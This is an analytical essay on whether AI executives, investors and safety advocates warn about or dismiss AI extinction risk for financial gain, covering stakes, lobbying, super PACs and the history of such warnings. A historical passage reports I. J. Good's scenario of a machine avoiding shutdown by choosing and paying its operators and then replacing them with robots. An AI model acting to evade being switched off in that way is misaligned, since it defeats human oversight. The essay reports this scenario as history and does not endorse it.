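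Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests other people's money in young companies in return for a fee and a share of the profits. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a basic confusion about what software is. In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised more than $15 billion for new funds. It has backed small companies and developers of open models that a licensing regime could ruin, but it has also invested in OpenAI. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board. Most of these interests benefit from light regulation, while the OpenAI investment might benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

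Yann LeCun worked at Meta for twelve years, then left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which Alexander values at $3 billion. The company works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It should be worth more if investors decide that language models are a dead end. LeCun called them a dead end for years while Meta was spending heavily on them, so his doubts can't easily have come from his salary. His lack of worry about extinction, which is a separate opinion, suited both employers.

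David Sacks is the only person in this group who held public office while owning his stakes. American law bars government employees, including part-time advisers, from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI later that year. White House lawyers wrote in the cryptocurrency waiver that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some tie to AI. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the ethics rules and that serving in government had cost him money.

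The count of 449 is a poor guide to value, because most software companies by then had "some tie to AI". Still, Sacks opposed an approval process for AI models while he held interests in hundreds of businesses that might have had to pay for one. That is a conflict of interest by the definition in the previous section, with or without a waiver. A waiver makes it lawful for an adviser to act despite the conflict, but it doesn't make the adviser's judgment more reliable.

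### Pay that depends on the danger

Salaries are also a financial interest. Andreessen argued in the same essay that professional researchers of AI risk are paid to predict doom and that listeners should discount what they say. He has a point, because if people concluded that the danger was negligible, many safety organisations would lose their donors, and their staff would need other work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. He draws a salary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. American charities must report the pay of their officers and best-paid employees in an annual tax return, so salaries like his are public. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both his salary and his royalties depend on people being worried, or at least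 curious. The worldwide halt he asks for would sharply reduce the value of any AI shares he might own.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, is a professor in Montreal. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The money belongs to LawZero, not to Bengio, but his research programme depends on it. He also co-founded Element AI, a Canadian company that the software firm ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2020.

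Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. For Hinton this is true only after May 2023, when, as Alexander mentions, he left Google. About a decade earlier, Google had paid $44 million for the small company Hinton formed with two students, and then employed him. In 2021 Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, named him among its investors. If he still has those shares, his warnings go against his financial interest. It is fair to call him "independent" now, though he has made money from AI.

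These sums are tiny compared with a founder's fortune. Someone earning $200,000 a year for forty years would receive $8 million, and Amodei's holding at the offering price was worth 2,500 times that. But a small stake can still sway someone. A researcher who relies on a grant to pay rent may feel more pressure from it than a billionaire feels from the prospect of gaining another billion dollars.

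Safety researchers inside AI companies have both kinds of financial stake. Hubinger's team would have no reason to exist if Anthropic didn't take the danger seriously, so his salary could push him to exaggerate the risk. But any shares he owns would gain value if Anthropic prospered, which could push him to believe that his employer has the risk under control.

### How much of this was hidden

People who accuse opponents of having been bought often say that the money is hidden. Very little of it is, as the table shows.

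| Holder | Stake and date | What would raise or lower it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | About $20 billion each at the offering price, November 2026 | Rises with the company's sales and perhaps with rules that hurt rivals; falls in an industry-wide slowdown | The company's filing, October 2026 |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion in shares pledged to charity, November 2026; personal holdings vary | As for the founders | Press estimate using the filing; individual amounts mostly private |
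| Tallinn | Early Anthropic shares that had made him a billionaire by November 2026 | As for the founders | Company announcement in 2021; wealth reported by Forbes.kz |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Early Anthropic shares, since donated | No personal gain from the donated shares | Company announcement in 2021; the gift is public knowledge |
| Altman | No OpenAI equity, May 2023; other investments of at least $2.8 billion, 2024 | Rises with AI spending and the success of OpenAI's partners | His own testimony; reporters |
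| Huang | A little under 4% of Nvidia, 2025 | Rises with chip sales; falls if developers train fewer large models | The company's filing |
| Andreessen | A share of profits at a firm that raised over $15 billion, January 2026 | Rises with the value of start-ups; falls with costly rules | The firm's announcements; his own share is private |
| LeCun | An interest in a company worth about $3 billion, 2026 | Rises if investors lose faith in language models | Press reports of the company's value; his own share is private |
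| Sacks | At least 449 investments with a tie to AI, November 2025 | Rises with the value of start-ups; falls with costly rules | White House waivers; reporters made the count |
| Yudkowsky | Salary and book royalties | Rises with public concern | The charity's tax returns; his book is on sale |
| Bengio | About $30 million in donations to his nonprofit, 2025 | Rises with donors' concern | The nonprofit's announcement |
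| Hinton | Sale of a company to Google for $44 million; investment in Cohere, 2021 | Cohere shares would rise with its sales | Press reports; Cohere's announcement |

Sacks comes closest to having a hidden interest. He was known to have investments, but his public ethics papers did not give the value of those he had kept, and reporters had to count them. Altman's outside investments also came to light mainly through reporters. Most of the others either announced their stakes or had them published under rules that apply to every listed company or American charity.

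The timing of a disclosure matters too. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, six weeks before the S-1 came out, readers knew that he had founded the company and planned to give away most of his equity, but not that he owned 1.4% of the company. Even when a stake is public, someone watching an interview in which a chief executive or investor gives an opinion about extinction may not know about it. The usual problem in these cases is that nobody mentions the interest when it would be useful, which is easier to fix than concealment.

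### Why fear of death need not outweigh the shares

A natural objection to the claim that people at AI companies offer reassurance for profit is that their shares would be no use to them if AI killed everyone. On this view, anyone at such a company who truly believed this might happen would surely speak up to protect themselves, whatever they stood to lose.

It need not. Imagine an employee who will lose $2 million in equity if she speaks out. She thinks her speech would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, which is generous for a single resignation or interview. She values her own life at $10 million, not far from the figure that American regulators use when they decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Her gain in personal safety is

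$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $10

She would pay $2 million for $10 worth of safety. Her speech would have to cut the risk by 20 percentage points for her to break even on self-interest alone.

That calculation uses how much she can change the probability of catastrophe, not her p(doom), and a person may be terrified of a danger she can hardly affect. A high p(doom) does make the money less attractive, because she may not live to spend it. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and assumes it would come before she could spend anything, her $2 million is worth $400,000 to her in expectation, which is still 40,000 times the value of the added safety.

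Even people with enough influence to reduce the risk can have a financial reason to stay quiet. Suppose a chief executive holds $20 billion in shares, values his life at $1 billion, and could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points by speaking out. The added safety would be worth $1 million to him, but if speaking out lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose $200 million.

The result changes if the employee also cares about other people. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. She would then have good reason to speak if she valued a stranger's life at more than $250. Economists call this lower risk a public good. Everyone shares the benefit but one person bears the cost, so people who consider only themselves will provide too little of it. Silence from someone with a lot to lose therefore doesn't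 show that they think the danger is imaginary. They may fully believe in it but be unwilling to lose money for everyone else's safety, or be barred by contract from speaking.

The same calculation applies to people who build the technology. An engineer who believes that his work adds one in a million to the risk gives up safety worth $10 to him by taking a job that pays him millions, so he can sincerely believe this and still take the job. A privately worried investor or chipmaker could likewise calm the public while barely reducing his own life expectancy. Fear of death is therefore weak evidence that a sceptic is sincere, and an equally weak reason to expect a frightened employee to speak out.

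All of this assumes that speaking out costs money. If warnings bring in customers or persuade legislators to restrict competitors, the $2 million becomes a gain instead of a loss, and even someone who doesn't believe in the danger has a reason to warn about it.

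## Does warning of extinction pay an AI company?

The claim that AI companies warn of extinction for profit has two parts, that the warnings bring a company money and that the company gives them for that reason. Each part needs its own evidence. A locksmith may earn $200 by telling a customer that her back door would not stop a burglar, and he earns it whether the door is flimsy or he tells every customer the same thing.

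Sales, share prices and lobbying records mostly show whether a warning makes a company money, not why the company gave it. Evidence that warnings don't pay would weaken the accusation that companies give them for profit, though a company could still give one because it wrongly expects to profit. Even if a warning does pay, the company may have given it for other reasons, and the best evidence of motive comes from cases where the company had to choose between the warning and the money.

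### Fear as advertising

A warning of extinction works as advertising only if people who hear it conclude that the product is powerful and therefore buy or invest more. The extra money also has to exceed what the company loses from people the warning scares away.

In the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, reported for Axios what people in finance made of the talk of AI killing all humans. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said that investors were looking at revenue. But he liked the attention that the warnings brought to Anthropic: "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow" (the meetings where a company presents its shares to investors). Peck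 also describes how the danger might raise sales. If AI is that threatening, companies and governments that could otherwise have chosen not to buy it will have to buy it to defend themselves.

The two analysts don't quite support the same conclusion. If the question seldom comes up in meetings with investors, as Sarma said, it does little to sell shares. The argument about defensive spending is more plausible, but it works better for some dangers than for others. A bank that fears a swarm of hostile agents can buy software to find the holes in its network, but it can't buy protection against human extinction. Frightened customers can also buy their defences from AI companies that never gave a warning, so the company that gives one bears all the embarrassment and gets only part of the sales.

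Other investors thought the warnings could cost money. Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried less about extinction than about an ordinary failure, such as the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. These are a few people's opinions, and none of them offered figures.

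Share prices would be better evidence. The usual method is to compare a company's share price with the rest of the market on the day of an announcement, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in September 2026. Anthropic sold shares in November for 41% more than investors had paid in the spring, so the warnings did not ruin the offering, but they may not have helped it either. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year had grown more than thirteenfold, which is enough to explain a higher price.

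The available evidence on public opinion doesn't suggest that fear made AI popular. In an account of why the industry's political funds had gone quiet, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thought the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and unwanted AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". In a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. Most of them gave environmental reasons or worried about their quality of life, so the poll is evidence that the industry is unpopular, but it is little evidence of how talk of extinction affected its popularity. People may also keep paying for a technology they dislike.

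The behaviour of competitors is more informative. If warning of extinction were free and effective advertising, other companies should copy it, yet most of the other large companies selling AI have avoided it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Zuckerberg, at least, expected such warnings to be bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

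Warning of extinction might still attract customers, but only for a company with little else to make it stand out. In 2023 Microsoft already had customers and did not need to frighten anyone to be noticed, whereas Anthropic was small and known mainly for worrying about AI. A reputation for caution may well appeal to a hospital or a bank, but a company can advertise its caution by talking about reliability and privacy, without mentioning extinction.

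Even hostile critics find the advertising theory awkward. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, concedes that the executives "have rubbished their own product", the opposite of what one expects before a share sale, and concludes that they must be desperate. But if boasting shows greed and self-criticism shows desperate greed, the theory will fit anything a company says. A company that stayed silent about the danger when silence was profitable would count against the theory, and Anthropic's share prospectus, which discusses extinction briefly, comes close to that.

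### Crowding out present harms

The distraction version of the argument depends on attention being scarce. If legislators, donors and reporters spend their time on extinction, they have less time for biased software, surveillance and pollution, and AI companies avoid the cost of fixing those problems.

In late 2023, about half a year after open letters made extinction a public subject, someone who works in AI governance looked for signs that it was drawing attention away from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, was the main new American policy, and it dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by software and had warned that extinction talk would draw money and attention away from such problems, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress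 introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction theory better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with extinction.

Donors did not obviously lose interest either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, well after the letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms, though they did not say by when.

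For search interest, the analysis used Google data from January 2022 onward. Its simple statistical model assumes that general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and present harms, and estimates what remains once that shared cause is removed. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by an estimated 0.3 and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly, and most of the other effects were too small to tell from zero. In the raw figures, interest in copyright, AI ethics and algorithmic bias was higher after the burst of extinction coverage than before it.

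The author cautioned that each piece of evidence is weak alone, and that the statistical model is certainly wrong in some respects because it omits things that could affect both kinds of search. Grants also take many months to arrange, so a change of mood in the spring might not have affected donations by the autumn. The author disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who worry about present harms. The evidence ends in 2023, before Europe began to weaken its AI Act, which is the main evidence for Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument that the story of extinction replaced the story of discrimination.

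Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, thinks the displacement is real. In the story ABC News carried, she said that talk of unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of mass surveillance, uncontrolled hacking or the use of AI in war. The week Coxon resigned is an example. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) lists two investigations that had just come out, one into the leading companies' contracts with the Pentagon and one alleging that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose AI. Coxon's posts and a mathematical breakthrough overshadowed both. Whatever Coxon intended, questions from reporters about extinction were better for his former employer than questions about activists would have been.

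An effect on one week's news may not last. Two months after extinction dominated the headlines, Americans were still concerned about their water and electricity bills, and they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The arguments companies use to resist regulation also matter. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, analysed 100 news articles by hand and recorded 249 instances of methods companies use to gain influence over the rules meant for them. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch; extinction was not among the most common. The study describes a sample of journalism and does not measure how much influence anyone had, and an article about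 a lobbying fight would not show which subjects never reached the agenda. But a company that wants to avoid a rule on bias seems to have more direct arguments than the risk of extinction.

Ryan Calo's version of the accusation also assumed that responding to the risk of extinction would be cheap, and he had reason to think so in 2023. By 2026 the proposals included a ban on superintelligence, outside inspectors with the same access as employees, and a halt to training. Any of these would cost a leading developer more than an audit for bias, so if a company raised extinction as a diversion, it was wrong to think that would be harmless.

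### Asking for rules that hurt competitors

Economists call an alliance between sincere and self-interested supporters of a law "Baptists and bootleggers". Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the idea in 1983 using laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking on that day was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they liked having a day without legal competition. Politicians could vote for the laws while quoting only the Baptists. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, with safety researchers as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from start-ups as the bootleggers.

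The phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" explains how a rule gains support, but not whether the rule is good. Closing liquor shops on Sunday has the same effect whoever asked for it, and if alcohol does as much harm as the Baptists think, the law may be good even though bootleggers profit from it. One person can also have both motives. An executive might sincerely fear extinction and also notice that the remedy would inconvenience a competitor.

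In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest because of industry's influence on the people who make it. A law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest. George Stigler's older theory, from 1971, concentrates on established companies that use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later theories also cover companies that get rules weakened.

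In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, rather than excessive ones. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems policymakers discuss) as a channel of industry influence. This gives the distraction theory some support. Wei and colleagues also note that some companies and investors, including Andreessen's firm, make accusations of capture that seem to serve their own interests.

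In the AI dispute, "capture" usually means Stigler's kind. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, thinks the American companies would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China, and may have found a story that lets them. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, notes that Silicon Valley says its machines could destroy humanity, but sees a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. If these critics are right, we would expect the companies to have pushed for strict, binding rules when legislators proposed them, especially rules that burden smaller competitors more.

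In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the Senate for substantial regulation. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei recommended requiring models to pass tests and audits before release.

California's bill SB 1047 (2024) then proposed something similar for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, and the state could have sued them for failing to do so even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered its support if legislators amended the bill. It asked them to drop enforcement before any harm occurred, along with a proposed new state agency, and argued that the law should concentrate on holding companies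 responsible for catastrophes they cause. The legislature made most of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain, and did not formally endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

A company looking for a barrier against competitors should have welcomed a bill like that. OpenAI fought it, and Anthropic used its influence to make it milder. Their responses are strong evidence against the theory that the two companies wanted harsh regulation. They are also a reason not to take the companies' Senate testimony at face value, because the bill's auditing and enforceable standards were roughly what Amodei had recommended a year earlier.

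California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need permission to release a model. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as meeting the state's requirements if they met certain federal or European commitments. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little change from it and made its rivals do what it was already doing. Its endorsement therefore fits both sincere concern and self-interest.

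SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which does not fit the idea that safety laws protect large AI companies from start-ups. A law without a size threshold would favour large companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be less than 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, but 25% of the annual revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Under SB 53, the start-up is exempt from the heaviest duties, and the same cost would be at most 1% of annual revenue for the developers subject to them. Such a law might hurt a large company's other large competitors, and perhaps a company growing fast enough to be about to cross the threshold.

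New York's RAISE Act was also aimed at the largest developers, covering only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for their models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, nevertheless objected in June 2025 that its fines could threaten smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul later got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the law closer to California's.

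Companies also disagree about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for it in March 2025. Three months later Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to forbid state AI laws for ten years, and called instead for a federal standard requiring companies to disclose how they test their models. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Amodei's position was more demanding than OpenAI's but much less demanding than the one he took in his 2023 testimony.

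Anthropic's lobbying in Washington has grown quickly from a small base. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), while Meta spent more than any other large technology company. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, lobbying on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its spending over the two quarters was about 2 cents for every $100 of its revenue.

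The capture theory fits Anthropic best on export controls. Limits on selling advanced chips to China hold back Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic loses no sales because it doesn't sell chips. It defends the limits on grounds of safety and national security, which may be good reasons, but the limits would also be profitable for it.

### Where the political money went

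Spending on the 2026 elections showed which rules people in the AI industry would pay to support. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, although its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC he would accept this as part of a comprehensive federal law. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, and Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Meta has its own committees for state elections.

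| Network | Main known donors | Raised | Spent on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | $80.8 million in election filings; the group said $125 million by the end of 2025 | $37.6 million |
| Public First | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the parent organisation; most others undisclosed | $12.9 million in election filings; the parent said over $80 million by June 2026 | $23.3 million |
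| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million in two committees that had spent nothing by June 2026 | $1.9 million by June 2026 |

The filing totals for the two large networks come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and its companion page on Public First. The networks' own claims come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Meta's sums come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker. The claims are higher than the filings partly because each network has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to report its donors. Public First's committees have spent more than they report raising, and their parent presumably made up the difference. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million given to groups of this kind by late September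 by AI companies and a handful of their leaders and investors.

Anthropic barred the use of its gift for elections, so the money was meant to pay for educating the public about AI policy. The restriction has limited effect, because Anthropic's paying for education can free other donors' money for elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as signed, but according to CNBC, it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the tougher version. So one of OpenAI's two best-known leaders was paying to defeat a politician for being too strict about AI three months before the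 other called for the industry to slow down.

In the general election, the networks mostly backed candidates in safe seats, and most of the Republicans either side supported in close races lost. By October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan reports that the super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the full cycle.

The AI industry's largest political fund has opposed regulation, which it would not have done if the warnings were an industry scheme to obtain regulation. Most of the money for strict rules came from or through Anthropic's side, while most of the money against them came from investors and from the president of a company whose chief executive also warns of catastrophe. Anthropic could still be a bootlegger, because a company might fund the cause it preaches either out of sincerity or because it expects the rules to help it. Its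 preference for milder laws in California suggests that it wanted rules it could accept more than it wanted to shut out competitors or save the world.

### Who would gain from OpenAI's limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer could exceed a limit only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. It argues for continuing to build AI and for limiting it, both in order to keep people in control.

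The gains from a limit depend on where it is set and which companies it binds. A limit just above today's best models would stop the leaders and let everyone else catch up. Prices would fall, which would benefit customers but not the leaders' investors. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. The limit would also save both companies the cost of training the next generation, and that saving could be worth a lot if their customers had nowhere better to go. David Sacks warns of such a cartel, but it would work only if the followers stayed behind, which a limit on the leaders makes less likely.

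If the limit lay far above current models, it wouldn't restrict anyone for a while, but whoever proposed it would get credit immediately. If it bound only the companies that signed, those that didn't, including developers in China, would benefit most. And if exceeding the limit required safeguards that only the richest companies could demonstrate, the rule would protect those companies from smaller rivals in the way Stigler described.

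The choice of measure matters as well. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. The limit would barely constrain a company with an advantage in that kind of training. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, so he has a motive to object too, but anyone with the technical knowledge can check his objection.

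Brockman signed this proposal in the same year that his money supported a campaign for light regulation. Someone who trusts developers to restrain one another and distrusts state legislatures could consistently hold both positions. Together, they would also let the companies set the limits and prevent states from adding to them, which is what Stoller complains of. The proposal would look more like a sacrifice if OpenAI asked Congress to make the limits binding and to have someone else set them.

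### Why not shut the company down?

In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) imagines a fertiliser company that discovers its product causes cancer and could kill millions. The company would be right to warn people, but nobody would take it seriously if it kept producing the fertiliser in large quantities. Baker argues that if Musk, Altman and Amodei believe what they say, they should shut their companies down, even if it means they are "no longer absurdly rich".

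Baker doesn't rule out extinction, though he thinks a nuclear war is more likely. He suspects the executives really fear a smaller disaster, such as an AI system that destroys a bank's records or causes crashes at road junctions, because the lawsuits would bankrupt them. On his theory, they are warning the government so that it will protect them from liability and perhaps subsidize them. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 doesn't fit this theory well, since the company asked California to rely more on liability for actual catastrophes. A company that has spent years publicly warning that its product might cause a disaster will also struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen one.

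The usual answer, and Amodei's, is that rivals would carry on. Closing the fertiliser company takes its poison off the market, but if one AI company closed, its customers and many of its engineers would go to the others. An executive who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it stays in the race and 11% if it leaves. She might therefore keep making a product that she sincerely believes could kill everyone.

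All her competitors can reason the same way. Suppose the risk is 10% if every company keeps building, 11% if any one of them quits and 2% if they all stop. Each company then lowers the risk by building as long as the others do, but all of them would be safer if they stopped together. A sincere executive would keep building and call for a joint halt, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman did in September. OpenAI's representatives told reporters that they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Continued building is therefore weak evidence that the warnings are insincere. A call for a joint halt is also weak evidence of sincerity, because companies that wanted to stop competing would make the same call.

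The reply about rivals depends entirely on the estimate that the risk would be 11% without the company. The company may speed up the race by training engineers who then leave, by showing competitors what is possible or by forcing them to match each new model. If so, the true figure without it might be 9%, and the executive should close the company. She makes the estimate herself, and a founder with $20 billion in shares has a strong incentive to arrive at 11%. Nobody outside the company can check the figure, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed.

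A company could also stop racing without closing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, told Mills that the leading companies should stop putting their computing power into better models. A company that did so could keep its staff, sell the models it already has and study how to control them. It would lose ground to its rivals and eventually lose its income, but it could survive for some time, and the argument that rivals would carry on is much weaker against this course than against closing. Kokotajlo says that employees still invite him to speak and that people inside the companies constantly discuss whether to stop and whether they are "the good guys". That sounds more like divided loyalty than a marketing plan, though he has mainly met people who wanted to hear him.

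By this reasoning, a company that always has rivals could also justify continuing at a 10%, 30% or 60% risk, as long as it thinks itself a little safer than the company that would replace it. Someone who sincerely makes this argument could say in advance which test result or accident would make them stop, whatever competitors were doing, and let outsiders judge whether it had happened. Anthropic once had a pledge of that kind and removed it. The argument also does not settle who should keep the profits, because the founders of a careful company would have the same reason to stay in the race if they owned no shares.

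## Did the warnings come before the money, and have they proved right?

People warned that machines might displace or destroy humanity long before anyone could get rich from AI. Some people who now own large stakes in AI companies also warned about the danger before their companies existed, although they sounded much less worried then.

### Warnings from before the industry

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts a timeline of such warnings with his. Butler was at least half joking, but Alan Turing was serious when he raised the danger in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel humbled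 and had reason to be anxious.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, supplied the argument that risk advocates still use. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would end in either Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He developed the idea in a 1965 paper. At the time he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He wrote that the first machine to surpass every human intellect would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

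Good also wanted someone to build it. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* notes that he thought the "survival of man" depended on it. In a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival". Dario Amodei's combination of views, that AI could kill everyone and that careful people should build it anyway, is therefore older than any AI company, and Good held it while earning a researcher's salary.

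In 1970 he proposed an association to study the danger and explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

By the early 2000s a few people were working on the problem full time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* described a superintelligence whose makers mistakenly give it goals "that lead it to annihilate humankind". Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which then had another name, to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Within a few years he decided that this could kill everyone and turned the institute towards preventing it. Donors paid him both before and after the change, so it brought him no obvious financial gain.

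These people did not reach their views independently. Good knew Turing. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good at length in *The coming technological singularity* (1993), and Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than their number suggests, but it is stronger evidence about motive, because none of them had an AI fortune to protect.

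Shane Legg warned about superintelligent machines two years before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. His 2008 doctoral thesis ended by suggesting that such a machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. He was then at a Swiss research institute and later moved to University College London, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

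A year later he told the website LessWrong that AI was the "number 1 risk for this century". NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* repeated those words in 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million. When he was asked in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He had a stake by the time of the interview, but not when he wrote the thesis.

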